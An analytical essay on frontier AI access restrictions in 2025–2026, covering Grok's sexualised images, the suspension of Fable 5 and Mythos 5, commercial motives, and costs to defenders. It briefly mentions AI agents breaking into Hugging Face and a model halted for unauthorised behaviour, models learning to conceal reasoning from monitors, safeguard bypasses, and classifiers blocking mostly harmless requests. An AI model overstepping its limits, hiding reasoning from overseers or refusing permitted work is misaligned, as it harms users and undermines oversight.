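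Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, shows that keeping a model on the developer's servers achieves little if the rules are loose. In late December 2025, large numbers of users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Many of these would not meet the legal test that the Internet Watch Foundation applied, so the total isn't comparable with the foundation's. But an image generator built into a popular social network could harm far more people than one that users had to install themselves.

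X limited the image tool to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and about a week later said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The campaign group's count ended on 8 January, so it cannot show whether either step worked. Reuters journalists tested Grok after the second announcement and still got sexualised images from most of their requests, while rival chatbots refused the same or very similar ones. The test is useful for comparing the products' rules, but it measures refusals, not the number of people harmed.

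A count made in the same way after the restrictions would have been more useful, but could still mislead. The novelty might have worn off by then, and X acted when public anger was near its height. Some users may also have moved from public posts on X to Grok's separate app, where researchers could not see the images. In that case, a fall in public images would overstate the fall in images made, though it would still spare victims some exposure.

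### The 19 days without Fable 5

The suspension of Fable 5 may look like the best natural experiment available. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received the government's directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison, whose script tested his connection every minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

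The government suspended access because Amazon had reported a way past the safeguards, not because attacks had just risen, so a drop in attacks afterwards would not just be a return to normal after an unusually bad week. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, this was the first time a government intervention had suspended general access to a model.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so there was almost no earlier period to compare against, and attackers had little time to build the model into their work. They also lost very little when access ended, because Anthropic's other models stayed available. In the company's own tests, Fable 5 with its safeguards was no better at hacking than one of those models, Opus 4.8. Even an accurate count of attacks would probably have shown no change. That result would tell us little about the value of restricting Mythos 5, which lacks most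 of those safeguards.

A small effect would also have been hard to detect. VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws to its list in the first half of 2026, or about 52 in an average 19 days (495 ÷ 181 × 19 ≈ 52). That count would vary by about seven by chance, so researchers could not reliably detect a fall of less than about a quarter. Many exploited flaws also reach the list long after the first attack.

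The end of the suspension is no easier to study, because the product had changed when it returned. Anthropic had tightened the safeguards, subscribers could at first use Fable 5 for only half of their weekly allowance, and some users complained that it now refused basic biology questions. If misuse was lower in July than in early June, the stricter safeguards, the usage limits, or both could be the reason.

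OpenAI's models would not make a clean comparison group either. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the government also required a preview of the GPT-5.6 models before their wider release in July, so both companies' most capable products were under some form of government restriction at around the same time.

Anthropic's account of the suspension describes the new safeguards and its negotiations with the government, but gives no count of attacks while the model was suspended. The company could use its logs to check how many of the user accounts that sent Fable 5 dangerous requests between 9 and 12 June sent similar requests to Opus 4.8 after the shutdown. That would show how many of those users switched to a weaker model from the same company, but not how many went to a competitor.

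The return of Mythos 5 might be more useful for measuring how much losing access hindered defenders. The government let a set of US organisations have the model back on 26 June, while other partners in Project Glasswing waited longer. Anthropic could compare how many flaws the two groups found and fixed in the weeks before, during and after that gap. The result would be rough, because the groups were small and some partners may have waited only a few days, but the company already has most of the data.

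## Commercial motives, and the cost to those shut out

The companies that hold this data also sell the models they restrict, and critics have suspected them of commercial motives since GPT-2. The suspicion takes three forms, each of which needs different evidence. Some critics think companies advertise a model's danger to make it sound impressive. Others think companies cite safety for restrictions that are really commercial, such as those meant to keep secrets from rivals or save scarce computing power. Others worry that restrictions, and the laws companies propose to extend them, protect large companies from smaller competitors.

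A restriction can reduce harm even if all of this is true. Whether withholding a model stops an attack depends on what else the attacker can use, not on the company's motive. If a developer keeps a model's parameters secret only to stop rivals copying them, criminals can't download them either. Motive is more useful for predicting what a company will do next. A company that restricts a model because doing so is profitable will probably stop when it no longer is, even if the model is still just as dangerous.

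### Danger as advertising

OpenAI had nothing to sell when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and it gave the full model away nine months later. But publicity could still help it attract staff and investors. It set up a for-profit company in March 2019, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

However, a senior employee told Shevlane that the model's fake stories had alarmed his colleagues before the announcement. OpenAI also later reported minimal evidence of misuse and admitted that it had overestimated the immediate threat from unskilled attackers, which it would have been unlikely to do if its warnings had been only advertising. The concern was probably sincere, although journalists got to try the model before most academics did, which suggests that the company also wanted attention.

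The charge is more serious in the case of Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had a product to promote and was within two months of filing to sell shares. Schneier called Project Glasswing a PR move. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build interest in it, but he thought the caution was warranted this time. He cited maintainers who don't work for Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, said that AI-written security reports had been obviously wrong until about a month earlier, when they began to describe real flaws. Daniel Stenberg was spending hours a day on such reports for curl. Willison also looked for the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw Anthropic had described, and found a fix from March that seemed to match.

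The maintainers were describing reports written with models people already had. Their evidence therefore shows that AI had become good at finding flaws, but it doesn't show that Mythos in particular had to stay private. The Firefox exploits are better evidence on that point. Opus 4.6 had produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Willison noted that Mythos Preview produced 181 when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic ran both tests itself, but AISI soon found independently that Mythos was the first model to finish its simulated network attack. Anthropic's warning was largely true, although it was also useful publicity.

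Tech Trenches bases a broader case on timing. Anthropic filed confidentially for its share sale at the start of June 2026, and three days later its co-founder Jack Clark co-wrote *When AI Builds Itself*, which recommended keeping the option to slow AI development. Amodei's first essay on pacing AI came ten days before Claude Opus 5.5 launched, and his second came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. The writer admits that he can't prove anyone planned the timing.

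Such coincidences are also quite likely. If a company has ten launches or financing events spread evenly over a year, 210 of the 365 days are within ten days of one, so a warning published on a random day has a 58% chance of landing near an event. The warnings would have to cluster around these events much more tightly than this to support the charge.

Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence against the theory that the company used danger to attract investors. The filing does mention "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and nearly a third of its 335 pages are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. But long risk sections are common in such filings, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic was playing the danger down and trying to sound like a normal company. The evidence isn't strong, because companies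 write these risk sections largely to protect themselves from lawsuits, and they may speak quite differently to customers.

### Where safety and business coincide

OpenAI cited both competition and safety when it withheld GPT-4's size, hardware, training data and training method from its March 2023 technical report. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was a more important reason than safety at the time, though he expected that to change.

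Anyone could pay to use GPT-4, so keeping its design secret did nothing to stop a customer from misusing it. The secrecy could reduce harm only by slowing people who wanted to build a similar model and might release it with fewer protections. These people included OpenAI's commercial rivals, so the safety benefit and the business benefit came from the same effect. In a case like this, evidence about the restriction's results can't show the company's motive.

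OpenAI gave a similar mixture of reasons in September 2024 for showing users only a summary of the reasoning that its o1 model writes out before answering. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The monitoring argument is reasonable, because training a model to make its reasoning look polite may also train it to conceal what it is doing, and a developer that avoids such training may not want the public to read the reasoning. But this doesn't explain why outside safety researchers couldn't see it either.

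In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model whose reasoning anyone could read in full. The next month OpenAI began showing more detailed summaries of the reasoning of a newer model, o3-mini. If safety had been the main reason for the earlier limit, a rival's release should have made little difference. But competition explains this change better than it explains the whole policy, because OpenAI still withheld the raw text.

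Some people have suggested that Anthropic restricted Mythos because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Anthropic was short of capacity by the summer. In July 2026 it planned to remove Fable 5 from ordinary subscriptions and instead charge $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) the user sent and $50 per million the model wrote. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported that an Anthropic engineer said the model would return to standard plans when "capacity allows". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reported that, between May and October, Anthropic also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing from SpaceXAI.

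A shortage doesn't explain the form of the April restriction very well. A company with too little capacity can raise its price or ration use, as Anthropic openly did in July. It doesn't need to choose partners who maintain important software, or promise them $100 million in free usage. Anthropic has also lowered prices while keeping safeguards. Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) reports that by November it had cut the price to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share a base model. Fable still had classifiers blocking high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology. The shortage probably reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by being cautious in the spring, since it could not have served many more customers anyway.

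The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has criticised how quickly Mythos went from a warning to a product, in about two months. Anthropic had said in April that it eventually wanted to sell models of this class with better safeguards, so the release of Fable 5 followed its stated plan. The safeguards also removed most of the model's advantage at hacking in Anthropic's tests. Marcus's criticism is more troubling when applied to who made the decision, because Anthropic judged for itself that the safeguards were ready, just over a week after filing to sell shares.

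### The hidden limit on distillation

Fable 5's restriction on suspected distillation is the clearest case of one that serves both safety and business. When the model's classifiers flagged a user as possibly collecting answers to train another model, Opus 4.8 replied instead, as it did for other blocked requests, but at launch users were not told about this switch. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, reports that AI researchers saw the secrecy as an attempt to mislead users and hold back open-source work. Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June, two days after launch.

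The safety argument against distillation is that someone could use it to copy a dangerous skill into a model without safeguards. There is also a business argument, because someone could copy any valuable skill and sell it for less. Amodei said in October that distillation was generally "not a major threat to us commercially", in a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He compared distillation to exports of AI chips, which he wants to limit for national security and safety reasons.

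He may well believe this, but the company depends on customers paying more for its models when cheaper ones are available, and he gave no estimate of what copying costs it. It would help to know what the classifier blocks. A filter meant for safety should be strictest on hacking and biology, and should mostly allow someone to collect thousands of answers on contract law. If the classifier treats both the same way, commercial protection is the simpler explanation.

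Hiding the switch made sense for either purpose, because a copyist who doesn't notice it will train on weaker answers. But it could also mislead honest researchers. Suppose Fable 5 would score 80% on a test and Opus 4.8 would score 60%. A researcher who sends thousands of questions could look like a copyist, and if the classifier silently rerouted half the questions to Opus 4.8, the researcher would publish a score of 70% for Fable 5. A visible notice avoids this harm but gives up some protection against copying.

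### Rules that large companies can afford

Amodei's proposed law would require frontier developers to accept government or licensed testing, admit embedded evaluators and wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to build the next. Tech Trenches objects that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford all this much more easily than a smaller one trying to catch up. The arithmetic is on the critic's side. If compliance cost $50 million, it would take about 0.3% of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in revenue in the first half of 2026, but half the revenue of a company that earned $100 million. (The $50 million is invented.)

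However, the law would apply only to developers at or near the frontier. A waiting period that slows the leaders gives everyone below the threshold more time to catch up. The law would protect the leaders mainly from companies about to join them.

A draft bill that Anthropic promoted privately in Congress, and that leaked in October, suggests a self-interest other than keeping competitors out. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic later said it would revise that part. A company that wanted to use regulation against competitors would presumably ask for strict rules in private as well as in public. Anthropic's draft would instead have made it hard for the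 government to stop any company's model, including Anthropic's own.

### What caution has cost the companies

A company is harder to accuse of acting for profit when it gives up money. Constantin reported that Amodei, answering Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had been costly. Anthropic's biology safeguards are so strict that rivals advertise their own more permissive models. It refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, including those operating through other countries, and in February Amodei said this had lost it several hundred million dollars in revenue. He also said that releasing Mythos to everyone in the winter would have made much more economic sense than the four-month delay.

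Nobody outside Anthropic knows how much revenue that delay cost. The company took in an average of about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If a public Mythos would have added 10%, which is a guess, four months of waiting cost about $1.1 billion. The cost would be much lower if Anthropic had no spare computing power to sell. A shortage of computing power therefore can't fully explain the restriction if the restriction was also a large financial sacrifice.

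Some safeguards seem to have cost Anthropic business. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention rules, which help detect misuse, among several likely reasons why revenue growth slowed to 45% in the third quarter. He considers the sacrifices on Amodei's list real, but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced Anthropic to make them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also rejects the charge of hypocrisy, arguing that Anthropic had suffered real harm for one of its safety positions that spring.

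The strongest evidence on the other side is that Anthropic withdrew a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It replaced the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Calvin included this in his list of complaints. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

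Anthropic had its first models of Mythos's class in that same month and withheld them until June, which was more cautious than a reader of the new policy might have feared. But Anthropic believed it was months ahead at the time, and the policy allows it to pause in that position. The delay is therefore very weak evidence of what the company would do if it were behind. Calvin also quoted a comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place", which is not reassuring.

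### The delays of late 2026

Two later decisions came when competition was closer. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, saying that it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU. This counts against the advertising theory, because few customers want a model that ignores its limits. For the same reason, the halt is weak evidence that OpenAI made a commercial sacrifice. Its agents had already broken into Hugging Face, and another such incident could have cost the company more than a late launch, so it had good commercial reasons to wait as well as safety ones.

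Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks was less obviously in its own interest. If American rivals are about three months apart, six weeks is nearly half of a lead. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models. The separate pause in general releases affected products more directly. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, Amodei said Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of another model.

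Investors did not appear to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% at the opening, and the Associated Press reported that they closed up 15.9%. The share price is nearly useless here as a measure of what the delay cost, and critics could not safely take the rise as proof that caution is good for business. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy it. Anthropic's October prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the news wasn't entirely new.

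The delay has not yet reduced what Anthropic can sell, either. It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks earlier, and the model it postponed would not have been ready for months. Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The writer still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

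These delays are some evidence of Anthropic's sincerity. It is hard to find a commercial reason for moving more than 100 people off the next product, except that better security also protects the company's most valuable asset. Anthropic also went further than Mowshowitz expected by delaying alone, since he had read the prospectus as leaving any general slowdown to the industry as a whole. But a six-month delay while OpenAI took Anthropic's customers would be far more convincing than six weeks.

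### What would tell the explanations apart

A restriction is most informative about a company's motives when the company keeps it even though doing so costs it money. A developer could make its motives easier to judge by committing in advance to a specific test, such as withholding a model until a named outside team has searched for a universal jailbreak for 500 hours without finding one. If the team found one while a rival was launching a similar product, everyone could see whether the developer still withheld the model. The policy that Anthropic abandoned in February was closer to this kind of commitment than its replacement is.

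Exemptions are also evidence of a company's motives. A company that restricts a model because of the risk should exempt people who are unlikely to misuse it and can do a lot of good with it, while one that is rationing a scarce product will exempt those who pay most. Fable 5's subscription limits in July depended on how much users paid, and Anthropic never claimed they were for safety. Paying more was not enough to remove the hacking safeguards. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many applicants of each size it accepts into its restricted programmes. Those numbers would show whether a three-person team that maintains a widely used library waits longer than a large customer with a similar need.

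None of this helps much if only the developer can see what happened. Tech Trenches says that METR spent August to October inside Anthropic, and that the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Since then, Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access". They could confirm the training run's planned and actual start dates, and which safeguards improved in between.

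The evaluators could also check Anthropic's new rule that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to make future models more capable. The rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts. If the evaluators could see a log of every job that used the model during those 14 days, they could judge whether the exemption had become a loophole.

Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, self-interest can spread a useful restriction more widely than conscience would. But recruits and customers can reward only what they can see, so a company has more reason to announce a delay than to make its safeguards work.

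### Defenders on the lower tier

Whatever the motive, restrictions hold back people who would have used the models well. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), citing TechCrunch, some security researchers say the limits on Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's tier for approved defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the protections removed.

OpenAI's August figures support the complaint about the Blue tier. Blue access gave defenders almost no benefit on advanced security work, while the specialised model in the Red tier completed nearly every request. Blue members may well have gained more on routine tasks, which the test did not cover.

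The comparison with attackers is less clear, because defenders can download the same open-weight models. They fall behind only if their employer forbids it or they lack the hardware. But these programmes are meant to put defenders ahead, and defenders who have to use the same models as attackers don't get that advantage.

Developers' main remedy is to verify applicants, and OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. The professional body ISC2 estimates that 5.5 million people worked in cybersecurity in 2024, so even 10,000 participants would be fewer than one in 500. Most cybersecurity workers never write exploits, so the shortfall is smaller than this suggests. OpenAI has also announced a $1 billion initiative for defenders of critical infrastructure such as water systems and the electrical grid. Verification probably suits a bank with a security department better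 than a volunteer who maintains a software library, but Patch the Planet at least partly fills that gap.

### Blocked requests and lost research

Ordinary users lose less, but there are far more of them. Suppose Fable 5's classifiers fired in 5% of sessions, the upper limit Anthropic gave at launch, and one session in 10,000 came from an attacker. Even if the classifiers caught every attacker, 499 of every 500 sessions they interrupted would have been harmless. That may be justified, since the harmless user still gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and the attacker might have caused enormous damage. The burden is greater for a biologist, whose questions were almost all blocked at first, than for a novelist who never sees a warning.

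Better classifiers can reduce mistakes, as Anthropic's 85% cut in biology blocks suggests, but perhaps only up to a point. *AI 173: AI Pauses*, a commentary from June, argues that nobody can cleanly separate offensive from defensive skill, because a model that can write secure code must also understand how code fails. On this view, a developer has to let some dangerous requests through or make the model worse at programming. That seems too pessimistic, since Fable 5.1 lets users search for flaws while still refusing to build exploits, which works for many purposes. But a defender often needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, so this rule still blocks some legitimate work.

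Outside researchers lose the ability to check what companies say. Without details of GPT-4's training data, they could not tell whether it included the questions in a test the model passed. After o1 came out, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was sending warnings to users who tried to make the model reveal its reasoning. One of them, Marco Figueroa, who managed a Mozilla programme that pays people to find flaws in AI systems, complained that the warning got in the way of his safety testing.

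Nobody has measured how many dangerous faults researchers would have found with better access. GPT-2 gives a rough idea of what can happen without it, since two of the groups that copied the model did so partly because OpenAI would not let them study it properly. Giving independent researchers supervised access therefore helps them and may also remove one reason to build an unrestricted copy.

### Concentrated power

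Project Glasswing's first partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Google. Including them makes sense for security, because billions of people use their software. It also let some of the world's richest companies repair their products with a tool their smaller competitors couldn't buy. The Stimson Center worries that such restrictions will become permanent, and that a few companies and US agencies will decide who gets to use capable AI and what it will answer. It does not accuse Anthropic of malice, and concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

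The commentary also argues that restrictions take money and attention away from repairing weak systems. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting the 2027 budget of the cybersecurity agency CISA by $700 million. That is seven times the value of the usage credits Anthropic offered its partners. But there is no sign that the restriction caused the proposed cut, and a government can pay for repairs while a company withholds a model. Restrictions even depend on repair work, because the head start they give defenders is wasted if nobody has the staff to install the fixes.

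Open-weight models limit how long any single restriction can concentrate power. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within about five months. But by then Anthropic and OpenAI had stronger models, so the same few companies still decided who could use the best ones.

When Fable 5 was shut down in June under a US government order that named only foreign nationals, organisations in other countries learned that a tool they relied on could be gone within hours, for reasons they had no say in. The Stimson Center expects some of them to turn to Chinese models instead. If they choose open-weight ones, American developers will no longer be able to monitor that use or cut off people who misuse the models.
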